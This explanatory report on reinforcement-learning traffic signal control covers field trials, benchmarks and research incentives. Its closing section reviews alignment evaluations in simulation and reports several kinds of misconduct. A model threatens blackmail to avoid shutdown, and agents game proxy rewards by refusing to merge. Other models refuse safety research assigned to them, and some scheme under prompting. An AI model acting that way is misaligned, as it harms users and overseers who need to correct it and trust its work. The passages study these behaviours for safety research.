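The Fraunhofer institute IOSB-INA, which does applied research in industrial automation, began its project in Lemgo in 2020 with about €1.2 million in federal funding. The project's partners included Stührenberg, a maker of signal controllers. Müller and Sabatelli's experiments with masking and randomisation, described earlier, belong to the same line of work.

In *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021) modelled one congested junction in the simulator SUMO. They counted the real traffic there in five-minute periods from 15:00 to 16:10, with separate counts for cars, motorcycles, two kinds of truck, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, and added the local bus timetable. The policy could stay in the current phase or request any of seven that traffic engineers had designed for the real junction.

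The engineers built a safety layer in LISA, a commercial program for planning signals. When the policy requested a phase change too early, the layer kept the current phase. The simulated lights followed the layer's output, so the policy learned from the signals that drivers would see.

Once a second, the policy received the reward:

r = −Σ ( queue + wait of first vehicle + 0.25 × wait of first pedestrian )

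The program scales the quantities to similar ranges, then sums them over all lanes and crossings. The discount factor was 0.98 a second, or about 0.82 over ten seconds. That is close to the 0.8 at which the controller in the earlier side-road example left a lone driver waiting indefinitely. The Lemgo reward makes such a wait less likely because the penalty for the first vehicle's wait grows every second.

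Training took 2,000 simulated rush hours. The table gives the averages over 20 test runs. The fixed plan used the phase lengths from the junction's existing afternoon programme, and the greedy rule chose whichever phase would shorten the queues most.

| Measure | Fixed plan | Greedy rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle wait (s) | 96.1 | 63.1 | 37.9 |
| Pedestrian wait (s) | 16.2 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
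| Average vehicle speed (m/s) | 8.5 | 7.3 | 7.8 |

The learned policy cut vehicle waiting by 40% compared with the greedy rule, the better of the two baselines, but cars drove fastest under the fixed plan. The reward measured waiting time as the wait of the first car in each lane, and the detectors covered at most 45 metres of road, so neither captured what happened to drivers at the back of a long queue.

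For the street trial, the team installed cameras and radar on the signal masts and put a computer in the roadside cabinet. The team could not lay new cables, so the cameras sent their data by Wi-Fi. The 60 GHz connection dropped out, and a 5 GHz connection was more stable. The computer sent the policy's requests to Stührenberg's signal controller, and a safety layer again enforced the rules.

Müller (2024), in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, reports nine comparisons between the learned policy and conventional control. Each used periods of one to several hours that the team chose for their very similar traffic volumes. The comparisons included medium and heavy traffic, but not light traffic. Camera-measured travel times were about 10% shorter on average under the learned policy.

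Because the cameras missed cars queuing beyond their view, the team also checked Google's data from drivers' devices for 300 metres of road in each direction. Travel times fell there too, which makes it unlikely that the policy simply moved the queues out of sight. This check and the matching of traffic make Lemgo's result better documented than Salford's, although the developers still did the measuring and made only nine comparisons. If each covered one day and conditions varied as in the example above, nine days for each controller would be just enough to detect a 10% saving. Careful matching would reduce the variation and make the evidence stronger.

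Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022) also reports cuts of 15–20% in noise and pollution for the project, but these figures come from simulation.

### Why the Lemgo forecast came close

Before the street trial, Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* (February 2022) reported a simulated improvement in traffic flow of 10–15%. The improvement on the street was about 10%, at the bottom of that range.

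Several factors may explain this. The simulation represented the junction where the policy would run, with traffic the team had counted there, so the policy did not face an unfamiliar layout or mix of vehicles. Including the safety layer in training removed the mismatch between requested and actual greens that can ruin a policy on real hardware. New cameras and radar supplied the kind of detailed measurements the policy had received in SUMO. With only one junction, errors could not spread to the next. Both figures were percentages, so errors that affected both controllers alike would largely cancel out.

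The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. "Traffic flow" and "travel time" are different measures, so the two percentages may match partly by luck. Müller had also said in February that the policy would need adjusting because the simulated drivers did not behave exactly like real ones. If the team adjusted it after seeing how it performed on the street, the result does not show how well the unadjusted policy would have done.

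The choice of baseline matters here too. A few months earlier, Müller and colleagues had simulated the same junction and reported a 40% cut in waiting compared with simple rules they had programmed themselves. Anyone who took that figure as the forecast would have concluded that three-quarters of the gain disappeared on the street.

### Back to simulation

The Lemgo team had planned to equip a street with ten signals, but upgrading junctions took so much work that it equipped only one. Fraunhofer kept that junction as a test site after the project ended in August 2022. In its 2023 study of whether other towns could use the system, Fraunhofer IOSB-INA assumed the network would need retraining for every junction.

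The follow-up project did not include a street trial. According to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK*, it ran from June 2024 to December 2025 with €141,254 in federal funding, about an eighth of the first project's. The team planned to develop a learned controller for several connected junctions and compare it with conventional control in a simulation of a busy street in Bremerhaven. The first project had not reached coordination between junctions, so it was reasonable to simulate that first. But it meant that Lemgo's street result still came from one junction.

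### Ingolstadt: designed for the street, tested in simulation

Ingolstadt, the source of one of RESCO's road models, came close to a trial. The KIVI project consortium's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Verkehrssystem Ingolstadts (KIVI)* covers work from October 2020 to June 2024 that aimed to test new AI controls in live operation. The learned controller adjusts the "T-times", the limits in each cycle within which the existing actuated program may start or end a phase, but does not choose phases itself. The existing program therefore still handles safety, and the green waves along main roads keep working.

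DRIVERS, a traffic model from the company GEVAS, uses data from the city's wire loops to estimate traffic across the network. Those estimates supply the demand in SUMO, where the policy learns which T-times to recommend for each traffic situation. In simulation, Meeß, Gerner and colleagues (2024) found that the policy improved traffic flow by more than 20% on average over the real signal plans, which engineers had already optimised. Most simulation studies use a weaker baseline.

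The pandemic delayed the sensors and made traffic unusual, so the consortium extended the project by eight months. Bus priority went into use at ten street signals, but the consortium reports no street results for the learned controller. GEVAS planned to turn the controller into a product, and a new project took over the data platform. In November 2025, *KI-basierte Verkehrsoptimierung* (Eckel, 2025) still presented a simulation of Ingolstadt with one learning program per junction, and described a real-world test as realistic in the near future.

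### Simulated and street gains compared

The table sets the gains reported from simulation beside those from the street. A dash means that the project's published summaries give no figure.

| Site | Gain in simulation | Gain on the street | Street baseline | Who measured on the street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Manchester, key routes, 2021 | 45% less waiting at six junctions | 30% shorter journeys (early result) | Existing signals | VivaCity |
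| Salford, one junction, 2021 | – | 23% shorter journeys | Existing signals | VivaCity |
| Cambridge, four junctions, 2021–2022 | – | About 1% shorter journeys | Recalibrated MOVA, also SCOOT and actuated control | Outside evaluator, summarised by VivaCity |
| Lemgo, one junction, 2022 | 10–15% better flow | About 10% shorter journeys | Existing rule-based control | Fraunhofer, with Google data as a check |
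| Ingolstadt | More than 20% better flow | No trial reported by November 2025 | – | – |

Lemgo is the only site where forecast and result can be roughly compared against the same kind of baseline. The two largest gains on the street were over existing signals in Greater Manchester, whose condition VivaCity did not describe, and the smallest was over a system that engineers had just recalibrated. There are too few trials to treat this as more than a pattern, but it matches the simulation results, where the gain also shrank as the baselines improved.

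### Large systems in Shanghai and Beijing

Far larger AI signal systems operate in China, but it is unclear whether any of them uses RL. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) describes a "traffic congestion management model" at 360 junctions. The police, who manage the city's traffic and so are reporting on their own system, announced in January 2026 that it had raised average speeds there by 12.9%. They describe a trained model that analyses traffic and generates solutions, which would fit an RL policy, a traffic forecaster or a program that searches for good timing plans.

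Published descriptions of two traffic signal systems in Beijing don't establish that either is a live trial of a learned controller. The company ZKBRAIN runs an AI agent in pilot zones that can produce 200 sets of timing plans in 50 seconds, using cameras and a digital replica of the road, according to Gong (2026) in *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter*. Producing many plans and testing them in a replica is a form of search, which needs no learned policy. The other system, in Tongzhou district, switches between separate control of each junction, green waves and regional coordination depending on the time of day, according to ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*. Conventional adaptive systems can do this too.

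### Who was first

Several researchers have written that nobody had run a learned signal controller on a real street, or that they were the first to do so.

| Date | Claim |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Müller, Rangras and colleagues: no real-world deployment of an RL signal controller to date |
| 2022 | Chen, Fang and Sadeh: no known deployments |
| February 2022 | Fraunhofer: first team in the world to test deep RL on traffic lights in real conditions |
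| September 2022 | Fraunhofer IOSB-INA: first successful use at a real junction worldwide |
| June 2024 | Müller: first RL signal control in live operation worldwide |

An earlier deployment in Greater Manchester contradicts these claims. Traffic Technology Today reported in November 2020 that VivaCity's system there had gone live early that year, two years before the Lemgo policy reached the street.

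VivaCity ran RL on live streets before Fraunhofer did, even if its first months in Manchester are left out. The system may not have been a learned one in those months. In Cambridge the company started with an algorithm that did not use AI, and it might have done the same in Manchester. The 2020 report calls the system AI but does not mention RL. In its 2021 account for Highways News, however, VivaCity explained that its controller used RL and had trained in simulation. By then a single policy had controlled five junctions, and an A/B test was running 12 hours a day at another site. Fraunhofer wrote in February 2022 that its own policy would be deployed on the streets "over the coming months".

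Fraunhofer could defend a narrower claim, because its February 2022 claim was about deep RL and VivaCity did not specify in its account whether its policy was a deep neural network. The later claims refer to RL in general. Fraunhofer also published its simulator, traffic counts and safety design, so other researchers can examine the Lemgo work in more detail than VivaCity's.

VivaCity presented its work at a British trade symposium and in trade magazines, while Müller and colleagues, like Chen, Fang and Sadeh, wrote for research conferences and cited mainly research papers. That may be why the Manchester trials went unnoticed. The claim that no learned controller had ever run a real junction was already wrong when those papers appeared. Trials on real streets are still few, though, and developers produced most of the published results.

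## Why few projects went further

Few of the trials in England and Germany led to anything larger. One explanation is that researchers earn publications by beating earlier papers on shared simulated data, and leave street trials to future work. The other is that few junctions have adaptive control of any kind, detectors cost money to maintain, engineers answer for failures, and cities buy equipment slowly.

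Both explanations predict that most papers will stop at a simulator, so we cannot choose between them by counting such papers. It helps to look at what researchers leave out even when they don't need a city's cooperation, such as code or experiment settings. It also helps to look at new signal methods without RL, which need approval from the same city engineers. If those methods reached the street easily, city practice would be a poor explanation for why RL rarely does.

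### What researchers published

*Reinforcement Learning in Urban Network Traffic Signal Control* (Noaeen, Naik and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 160 papers from 30 countries that applied RL to two or more junctions. The papers date from 1994 to March 2020. Only 22 appeared in the first 15 years, compared with 27 in 2019. The number using deep learning rose from two in 2016 to 18 in 2019.

Six papers did not evaluate their controllers, and the rest did so in a simulator. In 62% of the papers, all the test roads were invented, and in 28% they all came from real maps. Testing on real streets was one of the most common suggestions for future work. In *The Real Deal*, Chen and colleagues noted the same habit and blamed a focus on new methods over the whole chain from data to deployment. They drew partly on the same review, so the two accounts are not independent.

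The researchers also had few partners who could have given them access to a street. Eleven of the 160 papers came from universities working with industry, and one from a university working with a government body. Researchers may not have asked, or cities and companies may not have been interested. Computer scientists and transport researchers rarely worked together either. Computing departments wrote 98 papers without transport departments, transport departments wrote 36 without computing departments, and the two wrote 11 together.

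To repeat a Q-learning experiment, another group needs the training rate, the discount factor, and how often the program tries a random action. Noaeen and colleagues found that 86 papers left out the training rate, 60 the discount factor and 121 the rate of random actions. Papers that did mention these settings most often gave only a range of 0 to 1, which covers nearly any possible value. In the side-road example above, raising the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.95 determined whether a lone driver ever got a green light, so a paper that omits it does not fully describe its controller.

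Only ten papers came with code. In 27 papers, the only baselines were fixed-time or random signals, and a third of all papers compared the new controller with just one other method. Researchers don't need a city's permission to publish code or program an actuated baseline, so these gaps must come from research culture.

Results across deep RL could depend heavily on the random seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' averages differed enough to look like results from two different algorithms. A traffic paper that compared one run with one baseline could therefore report an improvement that came from the seed.

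### The same roads, year after year

Much of the work since 2019 uses the road networks from Hangzhou, Jinan and New York that come with the CityFlow simulator. *Back to Basics* does so even though its developers wanted a controller that could use detectors already in the ground, to make it easier for cities to adopt RL. Its code is in a GitHub collection called Amsterdam-Internships, but the paper reports tests on five junctions in Hangzhou.

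Pan (2023), in *Traffic Light Control with Reinforcement Learning*, tested deep Q-learning on synthetic traffic and on real data from one Hangzhou junction. The method cut waiting time by 57.1% to 100% compared with fixed plans. A 100% cut means no car waited, which can only happen if cars from conflicting directions almost never arrive together. Any controller that detects where the cars are would do well in such traffic.

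Reusing data is useful because two controllers are comparable only on the same roads with the same traffic. But once a dozen papers have tested controllers on the same 16 junctions in Hangzhou, a new controller can beat the others by suiting those junctions slightly better. In the RESCO benchmark, two designs that had beaten their rivals on regular grids did worse than a simpler one on the roads of Cologne and Ingolstadt. Relying on a few data sets is common in machine learning. Koch, Denton and colleagues found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) that researchers working on a given task were concentrating on fewer and fewer data sets.

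Researchers also need something new to publish, and a new algorithm is the most obvious choice. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that many studies had confirmed that a good description of the traffic matters more than a complex algorithm. Their simple rule, Advanced-MP, roughly matched the best earlier learning method.

*FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) continued the pattern. It adds drivers' planned routes, taken from navigation data, to the controller's inputs. Suppose two cars are waiting north–south and one west–east. A controller that uses only the queues gives north–south the green. But if four more cars will arrive on the west–east street within 30 seconds, that street will have five cars against two and should get the green instead. The idea is sensible, but a city would need a navigation company to share drivers' planned routes before it could try it.

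Much of the paper is about making simulation faster. Each time the lights change during training, the program has to recompute its forecast of future traffic. On the New York network, recomputing everything took 48 minutes, and Xu and colleagues cut this to 0.6 minutes by reusing the parts that had not changed. They also replaced the training simulator with a coarser one. Training became more than 30 times faster. The speedup helps a research group that has to train dozens of controllers for a paper, but it matters much less to a city, which would train a controller once and then run it for years.

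*VLALight*, from September 2026, takes video from several roadside cameras as input, which is closer to what a junction could supply. Its conclusion still refers to the "potential" of such models for real-world traffic control.

### The City Brain Challenge

In 2021 the KDD Cup, a yearly data-mining competition, gave researchers a much larger shared test. According to *CBLab* (2022), the City Brain Challenge had 1,156 teams and a simulated network of 2,048 junctions based on traffic in Nanchang, China. Teams tuned their controllers on one traffic flow, and the organisers scored them on another. This removed two weaknesses of ordinary papers, because every team used the same road network and nobody could train on the test traffic.

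Teams in KDD Cup's *City Brain Challenge* had to serve as many vehicles as possible while keeping delay acceptable, with demand rising until the controller could no longer cope. The simulator computed a delay index every 20 seconds and stopped the run when the index reached 1.40. ACM SIGKDD announced a five-person team called IntelligentLight as the winner in *KDD 2021 Celebrates Winning Teams of 25th Annual KDD Cup* (2021). *CBLab* reports that the team's algorithm improved a city's traffic efficiency by at least 31% in simulation.

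*DQN Control Solution for KDD Cup 2021 City Brain Challenge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail the method of the team that came eighth. The team submitted both a deep Q-learning controller and a set of hand-written rules. The rules gave priority to any lane where cars had waited more than about 200 seconds, then to pairs of lanes that were both crowded, then to pairs where cars were crawling. The table shows how many vehicles each version served on the competition's leaderboard.

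| Controller | Vehicles served |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 313,035 |
| One neural network | 313,035 |
| Average of ten neural networks | 314,467 |
| Neural network, with the rules overriding it in a few cases | 317,954 |

The rules and the single network got exactly the same score, probably because the scoring was coarse. On the team's own test data, nine versions of the controller produced only four different scores, which suggests that the score depended only on which of the checks, made every 20 seconds, ended the run. If so, the rules and the network broke down within the same 20 seconds. The single network scored well enough to place among the top 15 teams, so the rules alone would have too.

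Combining the two was better than either alone, but only by 1.6%. Training ten networks and averaging them gained less than 0.5%. The team also compared three rewards, which scored between 46,619 and 47,747 vehicles on the test data when the network could reconsider the phase only after 30 seconds of green. The team then added an ordinary traffic engineering rule by hand, letting the network choose again as soon as the queue with the green light was empty. With this rule, all three rewards scored 48,201.

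The competition still left out most of what a city would ask about. Controllers could read each simulated vehicle's speed, and the score did not account for pedestrians, buses or broken detectors. After the challenge, the organisers' follow-up, *CBLab*, sped up the simulator, added a tool for preparing traffic data, and extended the tests to road networks from six Chinese cities. This was useful to researchers, but it improved the competition and did not lead to use on real streets.

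### What a city has to take on

The obstacles on the city's side apply to any new controller. In *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm*, Wang, Severino and colleagues (2022) wrote that despite a rich literature on real-time signal control, few algorithms have come into wide use besides SCOOT, SCATS and ACS-Lite, an American adaptive system. Most of that literature does not use RL. They added that universities and research institutes develop the methods, while industry usually handles deployment.

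Adaptive control of any kind has been rare in the United States. In the early 2010s, the Federal Highway Administration estimated that less than 1% of the country's signals used it. Cost was one reason. *Adaptive Traffic Control Systems*, a 2010 survey of practice for the Transportation Research Board, reported an average of about $65,000 per junction. At that price, the 36 junctions that Fang and Sadeh modelled in Strongsville would cost about $2.3 million. Cameras and computers have become cheaper since then, so these figures reflect conditions when the first deep RL papers appeared, not current ones.

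Installation also takes work, and in Lemgo it limited the team to one of the ten signals they had planned. Procurement takes time too. In Cambridge, seven months passed between the trial's approval and the first junction switching over.

A city engineer also has more to lose than a researcher. Wei and colleagues warned in 2021 that a signal malfunction could cause accidents. Chen and colleagues expect authorities to distrust RL controllers until they have assurances about safety rules and can inspect and adjust the timings. A city rarely has to explain why it kept its old plan, but if it installs a learned controller and a queue blocks an ambulance, somebody has to account for the decision.

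### Four lunchtimes in Chattanooga

Wang and colleagues describe in detail what it took to get a new non-RL algorithm onto the street. The team, from American national laboratories and the University of Tennessee, tested its controller at four neighbouring junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The controller ran for two hours around noon on four days in June 2021.

The method was model predictive control. The program estimates how many vehicles are waiting for each phase, uses a model of traffic to find the green times that should serve them best, applies those times, and starts again with new measurements. In Chattanooga, it repeated these steps every four minutes.

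Most of the work came before the first day of operation. The city's engineers helped choose the site, one of the most congested in Chattanooga. Its junctions already had overhead fish-eye cameras. The city upgraded the software in its Siemens signal controllers, and Siemens supplied a server that could reliably pass commands to them. The researchers tested the data streams, the program and the connection to the controllers separately.

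The cameras gave a clear view only near the stop line, but congestion is easier to measure further back. The researchers therefore used each camera to view the road towards the next junction, and drew several virtual detectors on each lane. As a road fills up, the number of cars passing should first rise and then fall, so they kept only the detectors whose readings followed that curve. Even at this well-equipped site, some of the controller's inputs were estimates. Where no camera gave good readings, the program used a constant based on past observations, or speeds from the navigation company TomTom.

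The program changed only how each cycle was split among the phases, leaving the phase order and the rest of the existing plan unchanged. Software checked that the controllers would accept each new timing before sending it. Researchers and city engineers watched the junctions on camera throughout, including a view of a motorway exit where a long queue would have been dangerous. They restored the old timings after each session.

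The table shows the change in delay between noon and 1 pm. The first two columns use TomTom's data and compare each day with the same weekday a week earlier and a week later. The last column uses recorded tracks of individual vehicles from another company, Wejo.

| Day | Against the week before | Against the week after | From vehicle tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | −30% | −20% | −57% |
| Wednesday | −30% | −32% | −61% |
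| Thursday | −23% | −23% | −47% |
| Friday | −8% | −17% | −14% |

TomTom's data show an average cut of about 23% compared with either week, which makes it unlikely that a general rise or fall in traffic produced the result. The vehicle tracks show a cut of 45% for the same four days, so anyone quoting a single figure for this trial would have to say which data it came from.

Part of the gain may have come from correcting an old plan. Before the trial, the researchers had seen that westbound drivers turning left on a bridge got too little green time and their queue spilled back, while traffic going straight got more than it needed. An engineer could have shifted some green time to the left turn by hand. The trial had no period with a newly adjusted fixed plan, so its results do not separate the effect of new timings from the effect of recomputing them every few minutes.

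Engineers in Chattanooga worried most about queues that reached back to the motorway. Noaeen and colleagues found that 74% of RL papers simulated heavy traffic, but only about 5% included a way to stop a queue from blocking the junction behind it. Researchers who had talked to city engineers would probably have given this problem more attention.

The test led to a conference paper, which had eight Scopus citations when Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded the count. Months of preparation with a city and a manufacturer produced about as much academic credit as a modest simulation study. This does not prove that field work goes unrewarded, since many simulation papers also have few citations. Wang and colleagues described how they ran the test because they wanted more researchers to try field work.

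The Chattanooga team planned to use RL next, with a reward based on energy use. The same cameras, server and checks could have supported it, because nothing in the system depended on whether the program had learned how to choose the green times.

### Other systems without RL

Surtrac went further than Chattanooga's test. *Smart Urban Signal Networks* (2013), by Smith, Barlow and colleagues, reported that its first installation, at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, cut travel time by more than 25% and waiting by more than 40% compared with the existing signals. Surtrac needs cameras and a computer at every junction, so it was not cheap to install. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon University had a city willing to host it, and they later formed a company to sell and maintain it. The RL researchers who worked with Econolite came from the same university, but their published work ended with a simulation.

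Google's Green Light avoids most of the installation. Google uses driving data from its Maps service to work out how traffic moves through a junction, and recommends changes to the existing timings. A city engineer decides whether to adopt the changes, which can be made with the equipment already there. In October 2023 Google said that the system was in use at 70 junctions in 12 cities, and that its own early measurements pointed to a reduction in stops of up to 30% in the best case.

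Wang, Jerome and colleagues used a similar approach in Birmingham, Michigan, which they describe in *Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data* (2024). They used data from the small share of cars that transmit their positions to estimate how all the traffic was moving, then calculated new timetables for the city's signals. Delay fell by up to 20% and the number of stops by up to 30%. The city needed no new detectors, and its signals still ran on fixed timetables.

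Max pressure needs better queue measurements and has progressed more slowly. Its 2020 field trial used an optimised plan as the baseline, which may be why its 4% saving is smaller than the other figures.

How much a system required of a city seems to matter more than how sophisticated it was. Green Light and the Birmingham project changed the numbers in existing plans, and engineers could inspect every change before it took effect. In Chattanooga, the program adjusted green times within a plan the city already trusted. Surtrac required the most, and it needed a company to support it. Most RL papers describe a controller that would require even more, because it chooses any phase every few seconds, needs the position of every car, and cannot explain its choices.

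Methods without RL may not reach the street easily either. Wang and colleagues' remark about the small number of widely used systems applies to them too, and several of their successes are pilots. But small teams did get them onto real streets with equipment the cities already had, so city practice did not make field work impossible.

### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

An RL system did reach a large American road, where it sets speed limits rather than traffic signals. On Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, overhead signs can lower the speed limit ahead of a queue so that drivers approach it more slowly. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers led by Vanderbilt University trained a policy in a simulator and then used it directly on the road. The system covered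 17 miles and had 67 sign controllers. By April 2024 it had made about 10 million decisions, affecting about 8 million trips.

The researchers masked forbidden choices, as in the signal experiments described earlier, and added further checks to keep the posted limits within the state's rules. The policy ran without these checks intervening up to 98% of the time. This figure measures how often its choices were acceptable, not whether drivers arrived sooner or crashed less.

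This was easier than controlling a signal. The state transport department owned the signs and ran them from one control centre, so it could approve the change alone. The researchers only had to replace the program that chose the speeds. A bad choice was also less harmful, because it might give drivers a needlessly low limit for a few minutes but could not leave a side street on red or turn on two conflicting greens.

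Tennessee accepted the system's neural policy on a busy motorway, with checks around it that engineers could understand, which weakens the idea that public agencies will not accept such policies. The system also shows that a policy trained in simulation can go into daily use when somebody fits it to the equipment. However, it is the only such system, and conditions were unusually good because the road already had signs and sensors.

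Chen and colleagues mention that RL also moved out of the simulator in ride-hailing, where it assigns drivers to passengers. Researchers in that field publish at much the same conferences and face the same pressure to show improvements. But a ride-hailing company owns the software that assigns its drivers, collects its own data, and can undo a change the same day. This suggests that RL was adopted there largely because the companies owned the system.

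### How much each explanation accounts for

Research culture explains most of the gap between the number of papers and the number of attempts on real streets. The 2019 papers alone outnumber all the live trials of learned signals described above several times over. Small teams in Pittsburgh, Chattanooga and Birmingham found cities to work with, and there is no sign that many RL researchers asked cities and were refused. The missing settings and weak baselines also suggest that research culture was the cause, because they made the papers useless to any engineer who wanted to follow them up.

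City practice explains more of what happened after the first attempt than academic publishing incentives do. Those incentives barely affected VivaCity, which profits from selling equipment, yet its catalogue entry now lists detection and no learned policy. Fraunhofer had federal money and a manufacturer as a partner, and still stopped at one junction. Changing what journals reward would not have helped either of them.

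Neither explanation accounts for the size of the benefit. A city that can get most of the improvement by adjusting its existing signals, as the Cambridge trial suggests, has little reason to buy a new system, even if it buys quickly and its engineers are willing to take risks. Where signals are already good, this may be the strongest reason few projects went further. Where they are old and neglected, almost any update helps, and a new timetable is the cheapest.

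Timing also explains part of the gap. Most deep RL papers on signals date from 2018 or later, and street equipment lasts much longer than a research trend. But this explanation weakens each year, and it never applied to older projects such as Wiering's and MARLIN.

These judgements rest on a small number of cases. Nobody has counted how many RL groups approached a city and failed, which would be the most direct test. Such failures are rarely published, so research culture may look more to blame than it is.

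### Simulation as basic research

Researchers who work only in simulators can argue that they are doing basic research and that not every paper has to lead to a trial at a real junction. Wei and colleagues call simulation a useful alternative before that step. It would also be wrong to train poorly understood controllers on drivers who never agreed to it.

The history of max pressure supports this reply. Its field trial came 28 years after the original work on radio networks, and someone judging the rule in 2013 by its use on streets would have called it a failure. Simulation also lets more people take part. Pan wrote the 2023 paper on the Hangzhou junction at a secondary school, without needing a city's permission or a budget for cameras. The most damaging evidence against simulated results also came from other simulations, such as RESCO's.

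The argument that this work is basic research is strongest for papers that others can build on, such as those with a proof or a careful comparison with published code, even if the controller never runs a real signal. It doesn't excuse a paper that reports a large cut in delay against a weak fixed-time plan and omits the discount factor, which gives other researchers neither a usable controller nor a general lesson. The argument also doesn't cover claims about practice. Researchers who present a percentage as what a city would gain need evidence from real streets, or at least from a model that somebody has checked against them.

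Some work between the two does not require a city to hand over its signals. Noaeen and colleagues wanted test sites that included a detailed map, real traffic demand, the signal timings in use, and measurements for comparison. After their trial, Wang and colleagues built something close to this for the four Chattanooga junctions. They modelled the roads in SUMO, using traffic counts from the cameras and the city's own timings, and put simulated detectors where the real ones were. SUMO could not reproduce the two-ring timing that American controllers use, so they wrote a module for it. A researcher without a city partner could use such a model to test an RL controller against the city's existing timings.

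## How far alignment results from simulated environments have carried over

Alignment researchers use simulation for much the same reason as traffic researchers, because trying an untested system on real people could cause the harm they want to prevent. Much of the evidence that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it will pursue what its developers or users intend, comes from environments built to test it.

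Some simulated environments are toy worlds and games, where an agent steers a car or plane and a program scores its performance. Others are staged workplaces, where a language model has a job, a mailbox and tools, but the company, the emails and the tools' outputs are invented. In many tests a second language model plays the user. Questionnaires that ask a model what it would do are a different method, because the model never acts.

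A claim based on such an environment asserts more than that the system behaved well there. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) sets out the usually unstated premise, which amounts to:

rate of misbehaviour in tests ≈ rate of misbehaviour in real use

Good behaviour in tests is evidence about real use if the system follows the same policy in both settings. Otherwise, the same test record fits several policies that differ sharply outside the test. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that researchers should tie each claim to the level at which they collected the evidence: the model, its responses, whole interactions or deployment. A high score on a fixed list of questions would then support a claim about the model but not about a product built on it.

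### Cars that learned not to merge

One early experiment on misaligned agents used the same simulator as much of the signal research. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. The traffic setting used Flow, which is built on SUMO. The agent set the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers and did not control signals. In one scenario, cars from a slip road had to merge onto a highway. In another, one to four self-driving cars and 10 to 20 human-driven ones passed through a bottleneck that narrowed from four lanes to one.

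Pan and colleagues trained agents on four imperfect proxies for the true objective of short commutes with little acceleration, and varied the size of the neural network.

| Proxy reward | Did the true score fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
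| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

Average speed is an imperfect proxy for commute time because it can rise even as the average trip gets longer. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth, which the agent drives, is waiting to join. If it joins, all ten drive at 20 metres a second, and a one-kilometre trip takes 50 seconds. If it waits out a five-minute run, the other nine drive at 25, which raises the average speed of all ten to 22.5. Those nine trips take 40 seconds each, but the tenth takes at least 300, so the average is at least 66 seconds. The waiting car is in the same position as the lone side-road driver whom a queue reward left at a red light.

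Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road instead. Testing only the small networks would not have exposed this problem. Across the four settings, five of the nine proxies led to a lower true score, and in four cases the score dropped suddenly as the networks grew.

In most cases, agents exploited the difference between the proxy and the true score even though the two were positively correlated. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. When speed replaced commute time in the reward, their three detectors scored between 53% and 71%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

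The experiment shows that a policy can go wrong without any sim-to-real gap, because the proxy and the true score came from the same simulator. It does not show how often this happens outside simulation. The researchers also chose what counted as the true objective. In the insulin setting, they counted a policy as misaligned because it spent more money to lower a patient's health risk, which many patients would want.

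### Staged workplaces

Researchers usually test language models by staging a whole situation. In the best-known case, from 2025, Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless the user cancelled the plan. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said the team closed off milder options one by one, for example by adding to the prompt that the chief executive was on a plane. The model could still have accepted its replacement. The study shows what a model can do under pressure designed to produce that behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, said it did not represent normal usage.

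The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to make its staged workplace resemble a real one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5) as research assistants inside an AI company. The assistant was asked to monitor or change an AI model, sometimes one with its own name, and had chances to do the work badly on purpose. Another language model wrote the user's messages and the tools' replies.

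To check realism, Souly and colleagues collected logs of their own staff working with a real coding assistant. They ran summaries of the same tasks through the simulation, then asked each model which of two transcripts came from a test. Most models did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than the real sessions did. Souly and colleagues distinguish a realistic environment from a realistic task, because realistic tools can't make a task seem real if people rarely give it to an AI system.

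Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but all those they checked by hand were false alarms. The two newer Claude models often openly refused to help with safety research they described as inappropriate. The researchers warn that a model might sabotage work only when it was very unlikely to be caught, and that they tried a limited set of scenarios. Their figures also depend on how they count, because the simulator could rewind a conversation and try again after a model refused or mentioned testing.

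In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models tasks in Google DeepMind's own alignment research codebases, with opportunities for the models to pursue their own goals. The models did not scheme unprompted, but some did when the prompt encouraged them to act more independently or gave them a hidden goal. When a model suspected a test, those prompts were usually the reason, so a prompt that makes misbehaviour more likely can also make a scenario less realistic.

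### Models that can tell a test from real use

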